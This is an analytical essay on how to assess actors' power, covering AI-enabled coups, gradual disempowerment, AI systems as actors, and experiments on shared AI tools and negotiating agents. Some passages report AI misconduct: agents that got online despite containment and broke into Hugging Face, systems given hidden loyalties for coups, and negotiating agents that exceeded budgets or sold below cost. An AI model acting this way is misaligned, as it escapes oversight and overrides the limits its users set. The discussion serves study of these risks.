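The engineer and the councillor tie on the sum only because of the scale used. The ratings put actors in order, but we can't say that a 9 for money is exactly three times a 3. Squaring each rating would keep the order on every dimension, but the engineer's total would then beat the councillor's by 164 to 100. Taking square roots would also keep the order, but the councillor would win by about 8.9 to 8.

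Many outcomes mix the rules. Taking the machine out requires knowing how to dismantle it underground, a crew that can do it, and a right to remove it, which could come from title or from a court order. The rule is then:

min(cognitive capability, effective agency, max(ownership, institutional authority))

This gives the engineer 1 and the councillor 5. A receiver, whom a court appoints to take charge of disputed property, might have the profile (6, 6, 1, 8) and would get 6. Taking the minimum of all four ratings would give the receiver 1, because that method wrongly treats ownership as indispensable. Even the mixed rule assumes that a 5 for money is comparable with a 5 for office, so it is usually safer to drop the numbers and ask whether the actor has enough of each thing the outcome requires.

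Whoever controls something indispensable has a *veto*, the power to prevent an outcome whatever the others do. The inspector can stop the tunnel from opening but cannot build it. If ten parties each have a veto and each has a 5 per cent chance of using it, independently of the others, the tunnel has about a 60 per cent chance of going ahead. A veto is weaker if somebody can get round it, as when a court suspends an order or the contractor finds another supplier of discs.

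### Turning one strength into another

An actor who lacks something in January may have it by February, so an assessor should also look at what each actor could convert before the deadline. (The economist Amartya Sen's "conversion factors" are something different, the circumstances that affect what people can do with the goods they have.)

Expertise is easiest to buy when the buyer can recognise it. Suppose only one in ten self-described experts on soft ground really understands it, and a contractor can't tell which. If the contractor hires one at random, the chance of good advice is 10 per cent. Hiring ten raises the chance that at least one is right to about 65 per cent, but the contractor then has ten conflicting reports and no better way to choose among them. Renting an AI model can cut the search from weeks to minutes, but the contractor still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

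Expertise is hard to sell because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. The geologist could bet on her finding instead. If she expects the contractor's shares to fall by 30 per cent when the ground gives way, she could sell borrowed shares now and buy them back later at the lower price. She would make about $300 if she sold $1,000 worth of shares and about $300,000 if she sold $1 million worth. Her knowledge is the same in both cases, so the size of her gain depends on the money she has or can borrow. Insider-trading law may also forbid the bet, since she learned about the rock while advising on the route.

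Officials control budgets and staff, but both pass to their successors. To become rich, officials generally need bribes or lucrative outside work during or after their time in office. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared British parliamentary candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Winning almost doubled the wealth that Conservatives left when they died, but had no clear effect for Labour politicians. Eggers and Hainmueller attribute the Conservatives' gain largely to outside work, such as company directorships. The same office was therefore worth very different amounts to politicians with different connections and rules to follow.

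Money can also buy office, as it did in much of the British army until 1871, when a rich man could buy an officer's commission. Spending money on an election is a much less predictable way to gain office. Michael Bloomberg spent tens of millions of dollars of his own money on his 2001 campaign for mayor of New York and won. In 2020 he spent around $1 billion seeking the Democratic nomination for president and won only the American Samoa contest.

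Cognitive capability wins other people's cooperation only when they have reason to trust it, and that trust takes time to establish. Suppose the inspector thinks that one in ten people who claim to read rock can really do it. Those who can are right nine times out of ten, and the rest half the time. After one correct prediction from the geologist, the inspector should put the chance that she is genuine at about 17 per cent, and after five at about 68 per cent. If the machine cuts 20 metres a day and tests a prediction every 50 metres, five predictions take about twelve days. Greater intelligence would not shorten this by much, because it would not make the machine dig faster, and even if the inspector knew that a real expert would never be wrong, five correct predictions would raise the chance to only about 78 per cent. Persuasion might work sooner, but it would work equally well for a charlatan,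 so a careful inspector waits until the digging has tested the predictions.

### Counting one advantage twice

A critic may object that the four dimensions are not separate, because each can strengthen the others, and that an assessor will therefore count one advantage twice. The contractor, for example, rates highly on ownership because it has money and highly on cognitive capability because it has good advisers, but it has the advisers only because it has the money. If it has $1 million to spare, a team of geologists costs $600,000 and a stock of cutting discs costs $700,000, it can afford either the geologists or the discs, so a profile that credits it with both overstates its resources.

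Shared causes also make it wrong to multiply probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose the businessman needs a lawyer and a crane, and will get both if the bank lends him the money and neither if it doesn't. If the probability of the loan is 0.8, the probability of getting both is also 0.8. An assessor who gives each a probability of 0.8 and multiplies them gets 0.64. The error is larger if he would also lose his crew without the loan.

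One criticism is that the definitions overlap. Effective agency includes tools, access and cooperation, and owners and officials get much of these through title and office. To avoid the overlap, an assessor can rate agency with title and office held equal. For example, two inspectors who hold the same post under the same statute differ in agency if one serves her orders the day she signs them and the other leaves them unserved.

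Dimensions can be correlated and still be worth distinguishing. Tall people tend to be heavy, but a doctor has reasons to record both height and weight. Swedish conscripts' cognitive and leadership scores were also correlated, yet academic economists scored high on one and low on the other. The four dimensions are worth separating when they could differ and the difference would change the outcome.

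### The intelligence curse

Owners and officials have always had to use their money or authority to get other people to work for them. According to several arguments from 2025, AI could do that work instead, and people would then lose one kind of power while keeping another.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful actors invest in ordinary people because they need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, who could leave for a competitor. If AI can replace most of these people, the return on investing in them disappears. Suppose schooling a child costs the state $150,000 and she goes on to pay $400,000 more in tax than she otherwise would. A ruler who cares only about revenue will still pay for her schooling. If AI does the job she would have had, he spends the $150,000 and gets no extra tax in return.

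Drago and Laine take the name from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse government and poorer people than others. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth, an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Extracting oil requires little labour, so a government funded by oil can neglect most of its citizens without losing much income. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but think the incentives have tended to prevail over long periods.

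People who don't work can still have power through their votes. Rich democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensioners because pensioners vote. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has used the revenue largely for its citizens' benefit. The evidence for the resource curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), using records going back to 1800, found no sign that relying on oil and minerals promotes dictatorship in the long run.

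Defenders of the argument reply that elections depend on people being useful. Pensioners can rely on the support of workers, who expect to grow old themselves, and a government that cancelled an election would face strikes and perhaps a mutiny. No oil state has ever been able to do without nearly all its workers and soldiers, so neither Congo nor Norway is an example of the case that Drago and Laine fear. Drago and Laine have a good argument that people would lose bargaining power. Whether people would also become poor depends on whether whoever controls the soldiers still has to obey election results.

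### AI-enabled coups

A president who cancels an election needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, just as Hume's sultan needed willing guards. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this requirement. They point out that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could deploy systems that obey only him. Their builders could also give them hidden loyalties, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

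Replacing people with AI may help a plotter more than it seems to, because people decide separately whether to refuse. If a coup needs twenty officers and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all twenty do so is only about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI system with the same instructions are likely to give the same answer, so if the system has a 90 per cent chance of going along, the chance that all twenty copies do so is close to 90 per cent.

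But as one commenter on the proposal pointed out, a plotter who no longer depends on people depends on the AI systems instead, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. Whoever maintains the computers could also turn the systems against him. A system trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse in all twenty copies, so identical copies are a great help to the plotter only if the system is loyal to him.

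The commenter concluded from this that if the machines keep the power instead of handing it to the plotter, his coup has failed, but everybody else has lost their say either way. The objection therefore gives an ambitious president a reason for caution, but it makes the public safer only if he heeds it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the strongest systems. These measures would restore some of the vetoes that twenty officers used to have.

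### Gradual disempowerment

In the arguments about the curse and the coup, some people stay in charge. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that owners and officials could lose their influence too, without any AI system trying to take it. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought. AI that outperforms people at almost everything would end that dependence. Firms and governments that insisted on human decisions would fall behind those that did not. Companies could then spend the profits of automation on persuading politicians and the public to allow more of it. Shareholders would still hold their shares and ministers would still sign laws, but their wishes would matter less and less.

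*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates formal authority from effective influence, and adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost all realistic means of restoring their influence. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge, so delegation need not mean disempowerment. For example, a minister who uses a system to draft regulations has delegated the work if she could switch the system off and have officials take over within days. If no one in her department still knows how to draft a regulation, restoring that ability may take years.

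The strongest objection comes from Davidson, who thinks that a few people would gain extreme power, rather than everyone losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. The people running the few states and companies that matter could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI were technically aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its developers or users intended. But he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

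Kulveit answered that most AI systems would work for institutions, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally running them. British tax officials still collect revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch, who centuries ago had a large say in how to spend it, now has almost none. An AI-run fund could similarly collect income in its owners' name while leaving them little say in how it is spent. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, so rich owners depend on an institution that may not serve their interests. If AI systems produce most culture, they will also influence what rich people want to buy.

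The British monarchy fits Kulveit's account less well than it first appears to. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed, so the monarchy did not lose its powers unnoticed. The later history fits better, because no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, although the legal power to refuse remains. Formal authority can evidently survive for three centuries after it has stopped mattering, but in this case armed opponents had first won most of the struggle over royal power.

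Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario of Kulveit and his co-authors lacks this kind of opposition. He argues that it contains only feedback that speeds the decline, and that it shows a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. If Drago and Laine are right, people whose work nobody needs would enter it without their strongest source of leverage, the ability to strike.

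Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario he had criticised, and found it more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt the models for customers. Many customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI are slower to deploy it, so their share of the economy shrinks and they cannot prevent the outcome they foresee. This version assumes that competition rewards carelessness year after year, which is a stronger assumption than competition alone.

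### Competition from automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to win in this ordinary commercial way, without a coup or a rebellion. They could copy their best workers, run day and night, and make decisions without waiting for meetings. How quickly they would win depends on how much faster they grow than other firms. Suppose automated firms start with 1 per cent of all sales. If their sales grow by 40 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 10, they reach half of all sales in about 19 years. If their sales grow by only 15 per cent a year, it takes more than a century, which gives voters, regulators and competitors time to respond.

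Market success would not by itself move power from people to AI systems. Davidson sees no reason why competition should favour AI systems that own their capital. A person who lets AI run her company unsupervised and keeps the profits will do as well in the market as an AI system that keeps the profits itself. Competition would therefore transfer decisions to AI systems while people kept ownership.

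An owner in this position can still intervene, but doing so may come to hurt her business. If she insists on approving every contract, her firm slows down and loses customers to its rivals. She may decide to overrule the system only once a year, and only on something important. She then has less control than before, but still much more than none, and calling her powerless because she rarely uses it would be a version of the exercise fallacy. The assessor should ask what she would lose by intervening once and whether she would understand the company well enough to know when to do it.

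Her position would change if the law let AI systems own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends AI-run corporations, which it calls "A-corps", against the objection that they would hasten human disempowerment. It argues that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps at a lower cost than taxing people, since a machine may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxed. People would also keep the right to vote and to regulate. But Kulveit and his co-authors predict that this kind of formal authority would lose its effect, so the fact that people would keep it does not answer their argument.

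Another objection is that an AI system cannot found a company because it is somebody's property. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) replies that only objects can be owned, so nobody can coherently go on owning a system once it is a legal actor. But a company is a legal person, and shareholders can still own all of it in the ordinary sense of controlling it and taking the profits. Giving an AI system legal personality would therefore not settle who controlled it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents with broad rights, including the right to form organisations, might disempower people through the legal system. It adds that the same could happen without such rights, as law and AI agents gradually adapt to each other.

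### AI systems as actors in their own right

An assessor can list an AI system among the actors without waiting for legislation. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that some AI systems are already a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper counts something as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. It excludes markets, which influence everyone but have no boundaries and issue no decisions of their own. The proposal concerns how institutions work, so it does not require AI systems to be conscious or to have legal personality.

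One of their examples is a fraud-detection system that freezes a bank account. It passes the test for a customer whose rent is due on Friday, because she can't bypass it, but it may not for the bank's head of security, who can unfreeze the account in a minute. Whether something counts as an actor therefore depends on who is dealing with it and how much time they have. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would answer that the bank also comes to depend on the system, as it redesigns its procedures around the outputs and its staff learn to work with the system instead of bypassing it.

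That dependence does not by itself give the system power. People also depend on bridges, which are hard to remove, but a bridge makes no choices to which an assessor could apply the counterfactual test. If the system freezes every account with a risk score above 80, it makes no choices either, and the power belongs to whoever picked 80. An assessor who listed both the bank and its software as able to freeze the account would count one decision twice.

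It makes sense to list a system separately from the people running it when it could do something they would not choose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face meet this condition, because OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet and they got online anyway. An assessor who treated the agents as part of OpenAI would have looked at what OpenAI wanted and wrongly concluded that Hugging Face's servers were safe.

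## Comparing actors who share the same technology

Suppose the contractor and the residents' association in the harbour city subscribe to the same AI model at the same price. The council will vote in March on whether to suspend the tunnel, and each side wants to win. The contractor's lawyer gives the model eight years of drilling records and asks it to find the weakest point in her draft argument. The association's secretary, who has no drilling records, asks it after work how to stop a tunnel. Both get sensible answers, but the lawyer's will probably sway more councillors.

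Two actors with the same access to AI can still differ in their power to change an outcome, so an assessor who compared only their access would wrongly call them equal. Long before anyone could rent an AI model, economists and development researchers had explained why equal access can leave people unequal. Experiments since 2023 have measured how much a shared AI system narrows or widens such gaps.

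### The same tool in different hands

A bicycle lets most people travel further, but it does little for someone who can't ride, someone who lives at the end of an impassable track, or a woman whose neighbours would punish her for cycling. These obstacles are examples of Amartya Sen's *conversion factors*, and later writers would usually class them as personal, environmental and social respectively. For an AI model, the personal factors include knowing what to ask and recognising a bad answer. A reliable internet connection is an environmental factor, and a boss who allows staff to use the model is a social one.

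An assessor needs to know which factors could change before the deadline. The secretary could learn to ask better questions by March, but she could not get records that the contractor keeps private.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, came to a more pessimistic view after years of trying to help schools and villages with computers. In *Geek Heresy* (2015) he argued that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have but cannot supply missing ones. In one of his thought experiments, a well-connected professional and a poor farmer get the same email account and the same time to raise money for charity. The professional will raise far more because she has richer friends and more practice at asking.

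Some tools compensate for weakness rather than amplify skill. Spectacles help people with poor sight and do nothing for people with perfect sight, so giving everyone a pair narrows the gap between them. An AI model can work either way. It amplifies the lawyer's skill when it criticizes her draft, and it works more like spectacles when it turns the secretary's rough notes into a competent letter.

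Firms also need things besides the technology. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors so often lose to imitators because they lack *complementary assets*, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. The British company EMI brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973. Competitors such as General Electric already sold equipment to hospitals and could train the staff who used it. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

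If every firm can rent the same model, the model alone gives none of them an advantage. The gains tend to go to whoever owns what is still scarce, such as private data, a licence, a large customer base or knowledge of where to use AI. In a recent field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups, researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganised production around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for it and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. But such knowledge is easy to pass on, so an advantage based on it may not last.

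### A contest with a shared tool

Only one side can win the council's vote. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. If the contractor's effort is x and the association's is y, then:

Contractor's chance = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. When r is 1, the chance is simply the share of effort. When r is larger, a small lead in effort brings a larger lead in the chance of winning. Suppose the contractor's effort is 3 and the association's is 1. A tool that both sides use could have any of these effects:

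| What the shared tool does | Efforts | Contractor's chance | Association's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 and 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Doubles both efforts | 6 and 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Adds 3 to each effort | 6 and 4 | 60% | 40% |
| Makes the contest more decisive (r = 2) | 3 and 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Adds 3 to each and makes the contest more decisive | 6 and 4 | 69% | 31% |

Doubling both efforts is amplification in Toyama's sense. It widens the difference between them from 2 to 4 but leaves their ratio unchanged, and only the ratio matters in this model. Adding 3 to each effort brings the ratio closer to even, because it multiplies the association's effort by four and the contractor's by only two. The shared technology would have this additive effect if it gave a competent submission to anyone who asked.

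The contest could become more decisive if councillors used the model to check every claim in both submissions, since they would notice smaller differences in quality. If the tool both narrows the contractor's lead and makes the contest more decisive, the association still does better than if nobody had the tool, provided that r stays below about 2.7. Above that, the contractor's smaller lead counts for so much that the association does worse.

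Two opponents can each have reason to buy a tool that leaves their chances unchanged once both have it. Suppose winning is worth $100,000 to each side, and a tool that doubles a side's effort costs $5,000. If only the contractor buys it, the contractor's chance of winning rises from 75 to 86 per cent. If only the association buys it, the contractor's chance falls to 60 per cent. Buying the tool raises a side's own chance by more than 10 percentage points whatever the other side does, and that increase is worth more than $10,000. Both sides therefore buy it, and each ends up $5,000 poorer with their chances still at 75 and 25 per cent.

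Before choosing which row of the table applies, an assessor should check whether one actor's success would prevent another's. For many outcomes it would not: if the association wants its newsletter in three languages, the contractor's access to the same model does not prevent that.

### Agentic inequality

The two sides rarely have exactly the same technology, even when they use the same brand. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) define the title term as disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in what the agents can do. They distinguish three dimensions: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They think agents raise a new problem because agents pursue goals for people instead of helping people pursue them, and can compete directly with one another.

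An agent needs both a model and software that connects the model to files, websites and payment systems, and setting up that software takes expertise. The secretary may be able to chat with a model for free but have no agent that could search the planning archive overnight.

An agent's quality covers its knowledge, reasoning, speed, reliability, disposition and the tools it can use. Agents can't be ranked in a single order from worst to best, because a disposition that helps with one task can hurt with another. Sharp and colleagues note that an aggressive agent may be good at haggling and bad at customer service.

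Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes a hierarchy of AI users in place by July 2026, made up of free users, paid users, power users, preview users and insiders. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, but only about 50 million of them paid. OpenAI offered its Sol model to selected partners before releasing it more widely, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations. Money alone could not buy access to Mythos, because an organisation needed Anthropic's trust.

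Many people also make little use of the AI tools already available to them. According to Axios, nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look things up. Teaching these users to do more with their current model would probably change more outcomes than moving them all to a better one.

Spending on computation affects how good an actor's AI output is as well as how much of it they get. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can attempt it. Customers pay far less to use one, but harder tasks cost more to run. Sharp and colleagues call the result a "pay-to-perform" dynamic, in which people who pay for a premium tier often get better reasoning or faster answers.

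A tool that helps the weaker side when both sides have one copy can hurt it when the stronger side has more copies. Suppose each copy of an agent adds 3 to its user's effort. With one copy each, the contractor has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the contractor can afford ten copies and the association only one, the efforts are 33 and 4, and the contractor's chance is 89 per cent. But extra copies may add little, since a council will read a limited number of pages. If the other nine copies together add only 2, the efforts are 8 and 4, and the contractor's chance is 67 per cent, still lower than if neither side had the tool. This is one reason Sharp and colleagues think that cheap, "good enough" agents could reduce inequality even if richer users had better ones.

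They add that users of identical agents can get different results because their skills and equipment differ.

### Workers using the same assistant

Most early experiments found that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise four of the best known, all of which used systems released before 2025:

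| Experiment | Participants | Average gain with AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals | Quality up by 0.45 standard deviations, time down by 0.83 | People who did worse without AI |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents (30–34%), with small effects for the most experienced |
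| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Weaker consultants (43%, against 17% for the better half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

Employers had already selected most of these people for similar jobs, so the experiments could not show what AI does to gaps in the wider population. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 and divided them by whether they had completed half of a postsecondary degree. In late 2025, each received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to work out the cause from several documents and write a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

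Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by 0.834, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. The more educated still wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they kept some of the benefit. But they scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated participants who had also used it. The assistant had made up for much of their disadvantage in education, but much of that help disappeared when they had to work without it.

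A gap can also narrow because the people at the top do worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied staff who answer customers' messages about returns and refunds for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Randomly chosen staff got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could change or ignore the drafts. On average, they worked faster and received better ratings, but as many customers as before came back with the same problem within three days.

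The weakest staff improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers returned. These staff used the assistant less than others did, so blind trust in it probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routine, since they spent longer away in other chats and answered more slowly. An assessor who looked only at the gap between strong and weak staff would have missed this decline.

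AI sometimes helps experienced workers more than beginners. In a 2026 study of more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of a shared adviser widening a gap. The experiment involved 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The researchers gave 322 of them an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 got business training guides, which people in such studies rarely read. The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times after it began, in the second half of 2023.

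On average, the assistant had no clear effect. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made businesses that had been performing below the median do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues put the chance of luck alone producing an effect at least that large at 2 per cent for the weaker businesses and 9 per cent for the stronger ones.

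Both groups asked similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from the messages whether an owner's business was above or below the median, and it was right 49.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Both groups also received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they differed in which suggestions they followed.

Weaker owners often chose generic advice. About 39 per cent of those without the assistant mentioned price cuts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by 11.8 percentage points. A price cut that attracts no new customers reduces revenue. Stronger owners found ideas that suited their businesses, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

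This explains how the same technology can narrow a gap in a call centre and widen it among shopkeepers. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise a shop's profit by 10 per cent and half would lower it by 10 per cent. An owner who picks a good one 80 per cent of the time gains 6 per cent on average, while one who picks a good one 40 per cent of the time loses 2 per cent. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 10 per cent, whatever their judgement. In most of the earlier experiments, people did narrow tasks for which nearly all the AI's suggestions were useful, whereas running a business leaves much more to the owner's judgement.

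David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access" and suggested that human coaches could help supply it. The result may also depend on the AI adviser. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might ask about a shop's costs before recommending a discount. But a better adviser would help the weaker owners only if it reduced the amount of bad advice they followed. The analysis of why the groups diverged was exploratory, and owners reported their own profits.

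A shared tool can also leave actors' relative positions roughly unchanged. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, found limited statistical evidence that generative AI's effect on sales differed between large, established sellers and small, new ones, though its estimates often suggested bigger gains for the small sellers. If all sellers' sales rise by the same percentage, their market shares stay the same.

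### Agents that bargain with each other

When agents negotiate a price for a buyer and a seller, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, at five budgets. The buyer's agent knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost.

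Stronger models generally got better deals, and the seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was selling, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the difference between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points. If this holds in real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent may save little, while a shop that does so could gain much more. Some agents also broke their users' limits by going over budget or selling below cost.

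All nine models are now out of date. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how much of a product to supply and for what payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. Among models from one company, the stronger model usually did better. When the buyer used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini instead of the stronger GPT-5.2 against the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent.

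When models from different companies negotiated, their capability poorly predicted their share of the gains. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against other companies' leading models, while Google's kept 48 per cent. Capability mattered much more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

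The agents' patience settings had the largest influence on how they divided the gains. Each setting was a number for how much the agent would lose from delay, and both sides knew both numbers. More patient agents can hold out for a larger share. The settings explained 90 per cent of the variation in the division that the experiment's design produced. Users choose this setting, so two users of the same model can get very different deals. But if every user chooses maximum patience, the advantage disappears and negotiations take longer.

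Liang and Xu report that Imas and colleagues (2025) tested the same point by letting different people write instructions for one model. The differences between the people carried over into the resulting deals and grew larger.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents traded with one another for a week without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the small model Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Opus 4.5.

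In those two runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same owner and buyer both times.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that favourable to Opus would occur by chance about one time in six. A person who sees only one deal has nothing to compare it with, so an assessor should compare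 prices instead of asking users whether they are satisfied.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. This is compatible with the results on patience, since naming a number may affect a deal more than asking for a tone. The participants were volunteers from one office, and Anthropic, which sells both models, has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one is worth paying for.

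### Better work and more say

A support agent who resolves 30 per cent more issues has more power over whether the next customer gets a refund quickly, but not over whether the company keeps her office open next year. The experiments on workers measured outcomes like the refund, but they are easily misread as also measuring power over decisions like keeping the office open.

Helping less productive workers can even weaken workers' bargaining power. The foreman's experienced crew cut 20 metres a day and a new crew cut 8, so the experienced crew could bargain with the contractor over the 12-metre difference. Suppose an AI guide raises the experienced crew's output to 21 metres and a new crew's to 17. Both crews cut more, but the contractor would now lose only 4 metres a day by replacing the experienced crew. The new crew does not gain the bargaining power that the experienced crew lost, because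 any other crew with the guide could replace it too.

Something similar may have happened in the support centre that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. Ni and colleagues note that the study's results are consistent with an AI system spreading the methods of the most capable staff to everyone else. If so, whoever controls the system keeps methods that skilled staff could once have taken to another employer. At the higher speed, about 4,500 people could also handle the same number of issues as the original 5,172.

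Pay depends on rules as well as performance, as the Argentine experiment unintentionally shows. For simplicity and fairness, Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others with the same education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group earned 25,000 pesos, the middle third half as much and the bottom third nothing. Each group's average pay was therefore fixed, so AI could not raise the average pay of the less educated even though it greatly raised their scores. A company that divides a fixed bonus pool by rank would produce much the same result.

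Over time, better work can give people more authority. If AI lets people without a degree do work that used to require one, they may qualify for jobs that come with a budget and staff, or leave and compete with their employer. But people also compete for promotion, and a tool that improves every candidate equally does not create another management post. The people who decide how many posts there are may use the same tool to conclude that they need fewer.

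### Questions about a shared tool

An assessor should find out who could take the model away from the contractor and from the association before concluding that they have equal power because they both use it. The developer could close either account, but the losses would differ. In the contest where the model adds 3 to each effort, the contractor has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If only the association lost access, the contractor's chance would rise to 86 per cent. The contractor also has lawyers and engineers to fall back on and could pay another supplier in advance. Harvard Business School warns companies against committing too early to a single AI provider, and the advice applies even more to an association that has no one who can interpret a drilling report without the model.

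The assessor should then ask which actors could use much more of the technology than others. The contractor might be able to pay for hundreds of agents, and the association for only a few. The extra agents would help a lot with work that is easy to divide, such as checking ten thousand pages of permits for errors, but not much if the council will hear each side for only ten minutes.

The resources each side could combine with the model may matter more than either of these. The contractor has the drilling records and an engineer who can judge which of the model's objections are serious. The association has neither, but its members may include the geologist, who knows about the weak ground, and several hundred people who can write to their councillors. An assessor who listed only money and data would underestimate the association.

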